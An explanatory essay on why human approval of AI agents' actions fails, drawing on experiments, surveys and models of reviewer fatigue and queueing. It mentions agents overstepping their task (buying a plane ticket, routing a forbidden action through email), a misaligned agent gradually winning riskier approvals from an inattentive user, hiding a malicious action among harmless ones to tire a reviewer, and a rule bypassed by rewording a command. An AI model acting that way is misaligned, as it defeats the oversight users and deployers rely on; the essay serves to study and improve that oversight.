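# Why human approval of AI agents' actions can fail when the approver lacks context or time

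## How propose-and-approve works and what its safety depends on

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by using tools to take steps such as running commands, sending messages or making payments. Many agents wait for a person to approve some of those steps before taking them. People in the field usually call this keeping a "human in the loop". They rely on it for safety because a person who can refuse an action before it takes effect can prevent the harm it would have done. Approval can fail even when the software works as intended, because the person may have too little time to consider the request or no way to tell from it that the action is dangerous. Most of the direct evidence comes from coding agents, although aviation researchers had found similar problems in the cockpit by 2001.

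A *proposal* is an action, plan or output that an agent puts to a person before it takes effect. The *approval gate* is the point where the agent must stop until someone approves or refuses the proposal. The *approver* is the person who decides, often the same person who gave the agent its task. The *designer* is whoever determines what reaches the gate, how often, and what the approver sees. This can be the developer, who builds the system, or the deployer, who puts it to use, and often they share the role.

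### One request, step by step

OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a page of developer documentation, gives the example of a customer-support agent that receives the message "Cancel order 123." The model picks the tool that cancels orders and fills in the order number. Because the developer has marked that tool as needing approval, the software records an interruption instead of running it, and returns the pending action with a saved copy of the run. The application built around the agent then supplies an approval or rejection, and the same run resumes from where it stopped. The saved copy can stay in storage until the decision arrives.

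This mechanism doesn't require anyone to look at the order. The documentation allows either a person or a policy to give the answer, and the sample code on the page loops over the pending actions and approves every one, presumably as a placeholder for whatever screen the developer builds. The quality of the check depends on what the designer puts at the approval step.

For a coding agent, the approver typically gets a short text prompt. One that Anthropic documents for its agent Claude Code is titled "Bash command" (Bash is a program for running typed commands). It shows a description, "Run the test suite", the command itself, `npm test`, and the question "Do you want to proceed?" If the approver says yes, the command runs. If the approver says no and adds a comment, the agent receives the comment as the reason and continues the task, so the refusal may lead only to a different proposal.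 A no without a comment normally stops the agent's turn.

The same prompt offers two other answers that reduce the number of later questions. "Yes, and don't ask again" creates a *standing permission*, a single approval that also covers later actions of the same kind. "Yes, and switch to auto mode" turns on an *automated reviewer*, a separate model or classifier that allows or blocks the agent's actions in place of a person. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans have started in that mode since August 14, 2026, unless the user had chosen another default. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

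### How a gate differs from watching, auditing and advice

At a gate, the agent does not act until the person answers, whereas an agent that a person watches and can interrupt goes ahead unless the person steps in. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) sort agents into five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An approver hears from the agent only when it cannot proceed alone, because it lacks a password, has reached a dead end or needs a signature for a consequential action. An observer has only activity logs and an emergency off-switch. They argue that choosing a level is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is, and they show one model with one set of tools working at all five levels.

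Auditing comes later still, after the agent's actions have taken effect, but it can find problems that a quick look at a result would miss. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) describe a team in a computational biology lab that was testing agents on routine analyses. One agent had to compare how a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It used a single fly to stand in for the whole group, and by luck that fly's speeds were close enough to the average for the result to pass. The team noticed only when it went back over the agent's steps. That was soon enough for a benchmark, but if an agent deleted a database, an audit would come too late to prevent it. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper that OpenAI published in December 2023, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues recommend a ledger of the agent's actions as a lighter tool than approval,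 since it can cover many more actions without slowing the agent much. They add that actions which people review only afterwards should be easier to reverse.

Propose-and-approve is most similar to systems that give advice, such as one that suggests a diagnosis to a doctor. In both, nothing happens until a person agrees. But the doctor then carries out the treatment and usually has to deal with the patient along the way, while the approver of an agent's command presses a key and the agent does the rest. Findings about advice therefore apply only partly to approval gates, and are most useful where the person advised does little more than sign off.

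### The case for the gate

Shavit and colleagues give an example that shows the design at its best. A user who does not live in Japan tells an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and by the time the user notices, it is too late for a refund. Asking the user before the purchase would very likely have prevented this. The user knows best what they wanted, so they need no expertise to see that the ticket is wrong, and they lose nothing by saying no. The white paper calls approval "a standard way to limit egregious failures", and Shavit and colleagues expect deployers and users to rely on it more heavily while tests of agents remain immature.

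The ticket is an easy case because several things go right at once. The general claim that an approval gate prevents harm depends on five premises.

1. *Harmful actions reach the gate.* Somebody or something has to pick out the consequential actions beforehand, and Feng and colleagues point out that an agent with orders to ask first may not reliably know which ones those are. Fixed rules have gaps too. In Claude Code, a rule that refuses commands beginning with `git push`, which sends code to another computer, does not match `git -C . push`, which does the same thing. Shavit and colleagues also describe an agent that may not take some action itself but may send email, and so persuades a person outside the system to take it.

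2. *The approver has time and attention for each proposal.* Two familiar problems threaten this. One is approval fatigue, the decline in attention to each request as requests repeat. The other is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite available signs that it is wrong.

3. *What the approver sees and knows separates harmful actions from harmless ones.* Often there is an information asymmetry, a gap between what the agent or the designer knows about an action and what the approver can know. Even the prompt for `npm test` has one. What that command does depends on a script stored in the project, and the prompt does not show the script.

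4. *What runs is what the approver approved.* A file can change between the answer and the execution, or a standing permission can turn out to cover more than the approver had in mind. Anthropic tries to limit the latter by offering "don't ask again" only where the prompt can show everything that the new rule would allow.

5. *The approver can afford to refuse, and whoever can repair the gate has reason to.* An engineer who has to explain every delay to a manager holds a veto mostly on paper. And if the blame for a bad approval lands on the approver, the company that chose how many prompts to send, and what to put in them, loses little by choosing badly. Passi and Singh observe that adding a confirmation prompt is often easier than designing a usable account of what an agent has done.

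The sections that follow test each of these against experiments, usage data and incidents.

Scholars have listed similar conditions for human oversight in general. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) draw on philosophy, psychology, law and computer science to argue that an overseer is effective only with causal power over the system or its effects, epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation to see the risk and what would avert it), self-control, and fitting intentions. They count attention as part of self-control, so good intentions do not help if watching a fleet of driverless cars is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Passi and Singh list knowledge, observation, control and intervention, and hold that intervention achieves little without the other three. They think builders and deployers have to supply most of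 these conditions, because the user cannot create time, authority or a readable record alone.

Both lists are mainly about the person and what they can do. An approval gate can also fail even with a perfect approver, if the dangerous action is never submitted for approval or if the action that runs is not the one that was approved. Sterz and colleagues cover part of this under causal power, where they warn against "pseudo-options" such as a stop button that does not work.

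### Counting the harm that gets through

A short formula helps to keep these failures apart. The number of harmful actions that take effect is

$$N \times b \times [\,g(1-c) + (1-g)\,]$$

Here *N* is the number of actions the agent proposes, whether or not anyone sees them. The base rate *b* is the share of those actions that are harmful, and *g* is the share of harmful actions that reach the gate. The catch rate *c* is the share of harmful proposals at the gate that the approver refuses. So *g*(1 − *c*) is the share of harmful actions that a person saw and approved, and 1 − *g* is the share that nobody had to approve. The catch rate differs from the approval rate, which is the share of all proposals at the gate that the approver approves. When nearly all proposals are harmless, careful and careless approvers will both approve nearly everything.

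The bracket simplifies to 1 − *gc*, so only the product of reach and catch rate matters. If every action goes through the gate but the catch rate is zero, the gate does no good. Feng and colleagues make a related point about safety tests. If one agent can earn money by itself and another can do so after a simple approval from its user, they consider the risks of the two similar, even though the second would fail a test of whether it can act alone.

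Suppose, as an example to come back to, that a company has an operations agent that looks after its servers. It proposes 200 actions a day to one engineer, and 1 in 1,000 is harmful. In 250 working days that makes 50,000 proposals, of which 50 are harmful, or one every five working days. The numbers are invented and chosen for easy arithmetic. If every harmful action reaches the engineer (*g* = 1), the results are:

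| Catch rate | Harmful actions stopped in the year | Harmful actions let through |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 45 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 25 |

Both catch rates are assumptions, and they are generous compared with the 13.6% that Anthropic measured among paid testers. Some harmful actions may also bypass the gate. If a fifth of them do (*g* = 0.8), ten take effect even if the engineer catches all the others, and 14 take effect at a catch rate of 0.9.

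The formula is crude. It counts a lost log file and a lost customer database as one harmful action each. It also treats a refused action as gone, although the agent may propose much the same thing in another form. If a proposal looks harmless but does something else when it runs, the formula is correct only if "harmful" describes what runs rather than what the engineer was shown. Most importantly, *c* is probably not constant. Sending more kinds of action to the gate raises *g*, but the engineer then has more prompts and less attention for each, and *c* may fall enough to cancel the gain.

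### Early warnings

Aviation used this design, and researchers had doubts about it, long before there were AI agents. They call it "management by consent" because the automation proposes a goal or an action and the pilot has to agree before it goes ahead. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) had 30 qualified Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descent scenarios while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Every scenario contained a conflict, either because the instruction had incompatible goals or because the flight deck's automation carried it out in the wrong way. The pilots often failed to notice the conflict, especially under time pressure, and so let the proposed action go ahead. They did worst on conflicts in how the automation carried out the instruction, and were most likely to miss those when the automation did more than they expected.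 Olson and Sarter attributed this to poor feedback from the system combined with the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do next. The pilots had a conflict to find in every scenario, while the engineer in the example above has one harmful proposal to find in a thousand.

OpenAI's December 2023 white paper on AI agents recommended human approval and then immediately named the same two weaknesses. Shavit and colleagues wrote that the deployer has to make sure the user has enough context to understand what an approval will lead to, and that this gets harder when the user must approve many decisions and so must make each one quickly. Their open questions included which actions should need approval, given how reliable an agent has proved to be at a task, and how to give users enough context before they answer. They also asked what practices, such as minimum review times, would keep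 approval of high-stakes actions from becoming a "rubber stamp", and how to evaluate whether human oversight was working.

Feng and colleagues still listed rubber-stamping as an open problem in 2025. They also worried that an agent whose aims differ from its user's could exploit a user who has stopped paying attention, and gradually win approval for riskier actions. Neither paper gives a figure for how often approvers catch a harmful action.

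## How often approvers stop a harmful action

A company that runs an agent can calculate the approval rate from its logs. The catch rate, the share of harmful actions that approvers stop, is harder to measure because someone has to know which proposed actions were harmful. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. The figure in March was 93%, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex, which may be true, but the approval rate alone isn't enough to show it.

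### What an approval rate leaves open

Take the operations agent again, with 50,000 proposals a year of which 50 are harmful, and let every one of them go through the gate. If *f* is the share of harmless proposals that the engineer refuses, the approval rate is

$$A = (1-b)(1-f) + b(1-c)$$

With a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the second term never comes to more than 0.1%. Nearly all of the approval rate therefore depends on how the engineer treats harmless proposals. Four imaginary engineers illustrate the problem:

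| Engineer | Harmful proposals refused | Harmless proposals refused | Approval rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 50 | 0 | 99.9% | 100% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Catches all harm but is overcautious | 50 | 1,450 | 97% | 100% |
| Refuses only harmless proposals | 0 | 1,500 | 97% | 0% |

The engineer who makes no mistakes approves a larger share of actions than Anthropic's users do. The two engineers who each approve 97% of actions differ in how much harm they prevent, since one stops every harmful action and the other stops none.

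An approval rate limits the catch rate, because an approver can't refuse more harmful proposals than they refuse in total. If *A* is the approval rate and *b* is the share of proposals that are harmful, the catch rate is at most (1 − *A*)/*b*. At an approval rate of 97%, this limit only matters if more than 3% of proposals are harmful. If one proposal in ten were harmful, someone who approved 97% would catch at most 30% of the harmful ones. If one in 1,000 were harmful, the limit would be far above 100%, so the same approver could catch all of the harmful proposals or none.

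Most refusals probably have little to do with danger. If one proposal in 1,000 is harmful, then at least 29 of every 30 refusals behind Anthropic's figure were of harmless proposals. That would fit the reasons developers give for stepping in. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a survey of 203 users of coding agents by Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), 65% said they intervene because the agent has misunderstood the task or is heading in the wrong direction, and 34% because it is about to run a risky or destructive command.

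Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval and 3% of its requests to run a single action. This comparison gives Anthropic a somewhat better argument than the 97% approval rate alone, because the same people are evidently able to say no. But a plan offers more to disagree with, and a user may reject one because they would rather do the job another way, so the comparison is weak evidence about how well users spot harm.

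A low approval rate also doesn't prove that approvers review requests carefully. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave volunteers 12 requests each from a simulated agent, half of them unsafe. The 20 volunteers who saw a conventional approval prompt approved 73% of all requests, a far lower rate than Claude Code's users. They still approved 66 of the 120 unsafe requests, so they caught only 45%.

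Measuring how often approvers stop harmful actions requires planting harmful proposals or finding out later which approved actions did harm. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends planting proposals as a test for agents in finance. Approvers would receive proposals containing a material error, and the software would block those proposals even if they were approved. The paper recommends this test because an agent has more autonomy in practice than the company's policy states if approval is a formality.

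In the running example, planting 50 dangerous proposals a year would measure a catch rate near 14% only to within about ten percentage points either way. It would also double the number of dangerous proposals the engineer sees, which could make the engineer more watchful than usual. Looking back at past incidents misses any harm that nobody traced to the agent, and it requires records. Only 41 of the 203 developers Wu and colleagues surveyed said they log or audit their agents' actions.

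### Anthropic's experiment with paid testers

Anthropic tested whether people would approve dangerous commands, and published the experiment in the same article as its decision to make auto mode the default. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, which contained none of their own code. They knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it, because only the text on the screen had changed.

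Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6%. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

With this many testers, chance would move the 13.6% by only about two points either way. A more serious problem is that the testers may not have behaved as people do at work. They had no stake in the project, and someone who knows that the machine exists only for a study has little reason to refuse even a command they recognise as destructive. The experiment counts that approval the same as a failure to notice the danger, which would make the figure too low for an engineer guarding a live system. Other features would make it too high. People tend to take more care when they know they are being evaluated, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous,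 whereas a harmful command in real work may look ordinary. The published results don't show which of these effects is larger.

The decline during a session is harder to attribute to indifference, because the testers had as little to lose at the start as at the end. But testers who read nothing get through prompts faster, so the sessions that reached 50 prompts may include more people who were careless from the start. Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when to show the dangerous command or whether it corrected for this. Some of the drop from 17% to 5% may therefore reflect which testers were still answering rather than the effect of answering many prompts.

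Even if the decline is real, it is the smaller part of the failure, because about 83% of testers who saw the command early approved it. Sending people fewer prompts might keep them as attentive as they were early on, but on these figures their early attention was already poor.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was defending a new default in its product and poor human performance strengthened its case. It chose the comparison, and the article does not list the planted commands. Its automated reviewer targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, so if most of the commands were of those kinds, the 89% reflects the cases the reviewer was built for. The company also does not report how often the testers or the reviewer refused harmless commands in the experiment, which matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would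 score 100%.

These are reasons to doubt the exact figure more than the direction of the result. If the true catch rate among working developers were three times as high, about 41%, most of the planted commands would still get through. Simon Willison, an independent developer who has repeatedly warned about the security of coding agents, accepted the finding about people. He wrote the day after Anthropic published it that "confirmation fatigue is real". He was less satisfied with the automated reviewer, which had let through the other 11%.

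### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic supplemented the experiment with records of people using Claude Code on their own projects. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, and included only accounts whose owners had agreed to the use of their data. A model then graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. The first measured the severity of the harm. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. The second measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action, so that Anthropic could exclude destructive actions that users had requested on purpose.

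Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Anthropic divided sessions containing harm by flagged sessions, so neither percentage is a catch rate, and the comparison depends on what the pipeline flags. Suppose equal numbers of manual and automatic sessions each include ten with serious harm, and the pipeline flags 160 of the manual sessions and 420 of the automatic ones. The shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, although the two modes are equally dangerous. This could happen if, for example, the pipeline often flags sessions because the automated reviewer blocked an action, even when no harm followed. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions it examined or what fraction of each mode's sessions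 the pipeline flagged, so readers can't rule this out.

Users picked their own mode, so the people in the two groups also differed. Those who worked on production systems may have kept manual approval because the stakes were high. Mistakes in their sessions would then do more damage, even if they were better at catching them. Some harmful actions in the manual sessions may never have been shown to a person for approval, since by June 2026 almost half of active command-line users had written rules that let certain commands run without a prompt.

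The comparison shows only that serious harm nobody had asked for took effect in real sessions where the user had manual approval switched on. The experiment could not have shown this because its commands were fake and harmless.

### What developers report about their own approvals

Wu and colleagues surveyed approvers about their ordinary working habits. They collected answers in August and September 2026 through social media, referrals and the survey platform Prolific, and kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, failed attention checks and suspiciously fast responses. They asked respondents, among other things, how often they approve each of seven types of agent action without close review.

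Of the 203 developers, 130 (64%) often approved at least one type of action without checking it closely. Only 21% often let an agent read secrets and similar sensitive files this way, the smallest share for any type of action. The largest, 36%, was for letting it use the internet, external services or connected tools, so developers do seem to pay more attention to some dangers than to others.

Wu and colleagues found little evidence that developers who are careful with an agent's code are also more careful with its actions. About half of the respondents, 105, said they carefully review most or all of the code that their agents write. Of those, 64 (61%) often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference small enough to be chance. However, developers who inspect diffs, which are line-by-line listings of changes, less often approved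 four of the seven action types without close review, including destructive commands and changes to production settings.

Developers who knew about the risks did not appear to review agents' actions more carefully. Of the 147 who were aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 103 (70%) often approved some type of action without close review. Of the 46 who knew of none, 20 (43%) did. Heavy users probably hear of more incidents and face more prompts, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers on safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone, also reported approving less carefully than others for six of the seven types of action. Because everyone answered only once, the survey can't show whether the awareness or the habit came first, and some developers may have learned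 of an incident by approving the action that caused it.

These findings are self-reported. People forget, and they may not want to admit carelessness even in an anonymous survey. Wu and colleagues also note that approving without close review can be reasonable when an action is familiar and low-risk, which is why they call it a habit and not a mistake. The survey contains no harmful proposals, so it can't be used to measure how often approvers catch them.

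In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on code review, 36 programmers each completed six tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the visible checks did not reveal. The programmers resolved 28 of 71 such defects. For 34 of the 43 they failed to resolve, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, but only for comparing one person's tasks with each other. When people reported more care than was usual for them, they had generally spent longer on the task and were more likely to have found the defect. People who rated themselves highly on every task had not checked more than people who gave themselves low ratings.

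Wu and colleagues mainly compare different people, which is the weaker kind of comparison. Their finding that most developers admit to approving some actions without close review is therefore more reliable than their finding that developers aware of incidents do so more often. The second finding might arise partly because people who follow security news judge themselves more harshly.

### Doctors approving drafted replies

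In a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Biro and colleagues tested approvers who were experts and could see the whole proposal on the screen. The study simulated doctors answering messages that patients send through an online portal. More than 100 American health systems now use AI to draft these replies, which the doctor reads, changes if necessary and sends. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the errors planted in the drafts, and PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises the design.

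Biro and colleagues tested whether primary care doctors corrected errors in AI-drafted replies to patient messages before sending them. Twenty practising doctors from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area each handled 18 messages, and four of the drafts contained errors. One misspelled the name of a medicine, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

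Only one of the 20 doctors corrected all four faulty drafts, and at least 13 missed each error. On average, a doctor caught about one third of the faulty drafts. Depending on the error, 35% to 45% of the doctors sent the reply unedited. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy and 75% called them safe to use.

The study is small, and with four errors the average depends heavily on which four the researchers picked. As in Anthropic's experiment, no real patient or project was at risk. The task also differs from approving an agent's command, because a doctor can repair a draft while someone at a permission prompt can mostly just refuse. But the doctors lacked two common excuses for a missed command, because they could see what would happen when they pressed send without looking up a hidden script, and they had the training to recognise a blood clot or ketoacidosis. They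 still caught only a third of the errors on average, which suggests that failing to understand the commands, or not caring what happened to a disposable machine, doesn't fully explain what testers missed in Anthropic's experiment.

### Applying the figures to the operations agent

At a catch rate of 13.6%, the engineer in the running example stops about 7 of the 50 harmful actions in a year, and about 43 get through. At the 5% rate that Anthropic measured after 50 or more prompts, 47 or 48 get through. With 200 proposals a day, the engineer passes the fiftieth prompt a quarter of the way through each day's work. If a fifth of the harmful actions bypass the gate, about 45 get through at the 13.6% rate, so sending all of them to the engineer would prevent only one or two incidents a year.

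The figure of 43 is an illustration and is not a sound basis for a company's planning. Other experiments with planted problems have produced quite different catch rates.

How often approvers stop a harmful action depends partly on how often they meet one and whether they expect it. The engineer Alex Wauters built a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock, and reported the results of 409,000 decisions in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (2026). Players caught about two thirds of the threats, but Wauters acknowledges that they knew it was a test and that about 34% of the commands they saw were threats. Some players also refused many safe commands. Although 35% of players caught every threat, only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

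Approvers also stop some kinds of action more often than others. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people with no professional software background supervise a simulated personal assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones. Of these participants, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, while only 7 let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. The phone call would have done little harm, and some participants may have wanted it. The 59.6% average therefore depends on how many actions of each kind the experimenter includes. Players in Wauters's game likewise missed 12% of obviously destructive commands but 35% of those that went beyond the task, such as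 reading a file of passwords.

The table sets these results beside each other. The last column applies each catch rate to the 50 harmful actions in the running example.

| Experiment | Approvers | Problems planted | Share caught | Harmful actions let through, of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Paid testers | One prompt per session | 13.6% | 43 |
| Biro and colleagues | Doctors | 4 of 18 drafts | About 33% | 33 |
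| Dissanayake and colleagues | Programmers | Silent defects in 2 of 6 tasks | 39% | 30 |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | Volunteers | 6 of 12 requests | 45% | 28 |
| Yan, approval of every action | People outside software | 7 of 18 actions | 60% | 20 |
| Wauters | Players of a game | About 34% of commands | 66% | 17 |

The studies differ in too many ways to show that approvers catch more when harm is common. The experiment with the rarest planted problem does have the lowest catch rate, but the studies also used different people, interfaces and kinds of harm. Dissanayake and colleagues tested the review of finished code, which takes minutes, while a permission prompt may take seconds. In none of the studies was harm nearly as rare as in the running example, where the engineer meets one harmful proposal in a thousand. Only Anthropic's testers had a single harmful prompt to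 find in a whole session, and even they met it far sooner than the engineer would.

The catch rate also depends on what the approver sees and how skilled they are. When Hossain and colleagues showed volunteers the user's original restriction and the history behind each request, the rate rose from 45% to about 76%. Dissanayake and colleagues found that beginner programmers resolved 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, though they tested only six beginners and seven advanced participants.

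An average catch rate also doesn't show whether the same people miss most of the harmful actions. Anthropic tested each person on one dangerous command, so its 13.6% catch rate could mean either that everyone catches about one such command in seven, or that about one person in seven catches nearly all of them and the rest catch nearly none. Wauters's results suggest that people differ a lot, since 7% of players approved every command they saw. Across many companies, the total is the same either way. But in the second case, a company with one engineer would let through either almost none of the 50 harmful actions in a year or almost all of them.

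## Too many decisions for the time available

An approver can only catch a harmful action if they have time to look at it. Suppose the engineer in the running example needs 90 seconds for a careful review, enough to read the command, open the script it runs and check which server it affects. Reviewing the operations agent's 200 proposals a day would then take five hours. If the engineer can spare only 30 minutes, they have 9 seconds for each proposal.

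The engineer could instead give 20 proposals the full 90 seconds and approve the other 180 unread. If the engineer chose the 20 at random, about 5 of the year's 50 harmful actions would get a careful look, and the other 45 or so would go through regardless of the engineer's skill. Spending nine seconds on every proposal might catch more or fewer, because that is long enough to notice a command that deletes a database by name but too short to open a script.

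The shortage doesn't depend much on the assumed 90 seconds per review. At 30 seconds per review, the day's proposals would still take 100 minutes, more than three times the time the engineer has.

### How delay builds up

Slow reviews also delay the work. An agent that waits for an answer to each request before continuing would be idle for at least five hours a day if it needed 200 careful reviews. If several agents share an approver, or one agent runs several tasks in parallel, requests also queue.

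Queueing theory gives a simple estimate of that delay. Let λ be the number of requests per hour and *s* the average review time in hours. Their product, ρ = λ*s*, is the approver's utilisation, meaning the share of working time that reviews take up. With one approver and requests that arrive at random, the mean time from request to answer is

$$W = \frac{s}{1-\rho}$$

At 90 seconds per review, an approver who does nothing else can handle at most 40 requests an hour. The delay becomes serious well before that point:

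| Requests per hour | Utilisation | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.50 | 3 minutes |
| 30 | 0.75 | 6 minutes |
| 36 | 0.90 | 15 minutes |
| 38 | 0.95 | 30 minutes |

Going from 30 requests an hour to 38 adds about a quarter to the load but makes the delay five times as long. At 40 or more, the backlog keeps growing. The formula assumes that review times vary a lot around their average, following an exponential distribution. If every review took exactly 90 seconds, the delay at 38 requests an hour would still be about 16 minutes.

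The approver therefore has a strong reason to hurry. At 38 requests an hour, cutting the average review from 90 seconds to 45 reduces the delay from 30 minutes to less than a minute and a half. The designer can also reduce it to 6 minutes by having the agent send 8 fewer requests an hour. Both would see the shorter delay the same day. But either change can let through a harmful action that a careful review would have stopped. If one proposal in a thousand is harmful, they may not see the harm for weeks, if they trace it to the approval gate at all.

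### Turan's model of a tiring reviewer

The queue formula assumes every 90-second review is equally good. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) models a reviewer who gets worse as requests add up, and uses the model to ask whether sending fewer actions for approval could make an agent safer.

Turan, an independent researcher, wrote a list of 125 actions that a coding agent might propose and labelled 83 of them as dangerous enough to need a person's approval or an outright block. A guard, which combines fixed rules with a language model, gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a threshold run without a question, and the rest go to the reviewer. The reviewer's reliability, which is the chance of catching a dangerous action, depends on how many requests have come before. If ℓ counts the requests so far and *C* is the reviewer's capacity, reliability is

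$$r(\ell) = \max\big(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \times \max(0,\ \ell - C)\big)$$

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25 requests. Each further request lowers reliability by two percentage points, to 60% at the 45th request and 20% at the 65th, where it stays.

A dangerous action can therefore get through because the guard never sent it to the reviewer or because the reviewer was too tired to catch it. Turan added up both kinds of miss at different thresholds. With a capacity of 25, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the guard sent everything to the reviewer, compared with 42% when it sent 64% of all actions. At capacities of 10 and 50, the best threshold also sent only some of the actions.

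Turan assumed the fatigue curve and simulated the result, as the paper acknowledges, so no person reviewed any of the actions. The decline Anthropic measured over a session gives some support to a downward curve, but its testers began at about 17%, whereas Turan's reviewer begins at 100%. The percentages also depend on a list in which two thirds of the actions are dangerous.

The improvement in this model comes from the guard dropping mostly harmless requests, so that the dangerous ones reach the reviewer sooner. Fatigue alone wouldn't produce it, because even an exhausted reviewer catches a fifth of the dangerous actions, and extra requests don't affect earlier reviews. If the guard dropped requests at random, sending everything would catch the most.

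This example applies Turan's curve to the operations agent, assuming a capacity of 25 and an engineer who starts fresh every morning. An engineer who reviews all 200 daily proposals has an average reliability of about 38% and stops 19 of the 50 harmful actions in a year. If a filter removes 100 harmless proposals a day, reliability rises to 56% and the engineer stops 28. But the gain disappears if the filter also lets 16 of the 50 harmful actions run without review. Whether fewer requests make the agent safer therefore depends on how well the designer can sort them by risk.

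Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action behind a stream of harmless ones. When the guard sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions were enough for the attack to succeed 40% of the time. When the guard sent 26%, the attack failed until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions. The simulation assumes the same attention curve, but any real decline in attention would give an attacker some reason to try this tactic.

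### A company that doubled its output

If overload does as much damage as Turan's simulation suggests, it should show at a company where reviewers suddenly have twice as much to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers at such a company from January 2024 to April 2026. It counted their pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they are merged into the program. In June 2025 the chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

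The total number of pull requests more than tripled, while the number of developers who reviewed them grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Yet the share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

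This is good evidence against the simplest version of the overload argument, in which tired reviewers soon let through a lot of broken code. It comes from more than two years of real work, with no planted errors. But automated review expanded over the same period, from about 19% of pull requests to 84%. It may have caught the problems people no longer looked for, or the missing human reviews may never have caught much. He and colleagues can't separate these explanations.

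Reverts also don't capture much of the harm that an approval gate is supposed to prevent. Developers revert a change only if they notice a problem, trace it to that change and decide to undo it instead of patching it, so an undiscovered security hole produces no revert. If a change leaks customers' data, a revert restores the old code but can't undo the leak. As He and colleagues warn, their measures don't capture defects, incidents or code that becomes harder to maintain.

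Rare harm would be hard to see in these figures even if every case led to a revert. The developers opened about 7,000 pull requests in an average month. If one in 1,000 were seriously harmful, that would be about seven a month. If reviewers went from catching half of those to catching none, reverts would rise by three or four a month, or about 0.05% of the company's pull requests. Growth in ordinary pull requests could easily hide that increase. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold as AI use grew, and the share of pull requests reverted stayed flat only because pull requests as a whole rose 1.8-fold.

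The study is more useful as a record of how a company responded to a queue, which it did mainly by letting work bypass its human reviewers. He and his colleagues measured the time from the first saved version of a change to the end of its review. Among pull requests that received a written human comment, the slowest tenth took more than about 63 hours before the surge, 114 at the peak and 73 in 2026. Across all merged pull requests, the same measure peaked near 66 hours and then fell because a smaller share received written human comments. Late in the period, the company began to approve some pull requests automatically.

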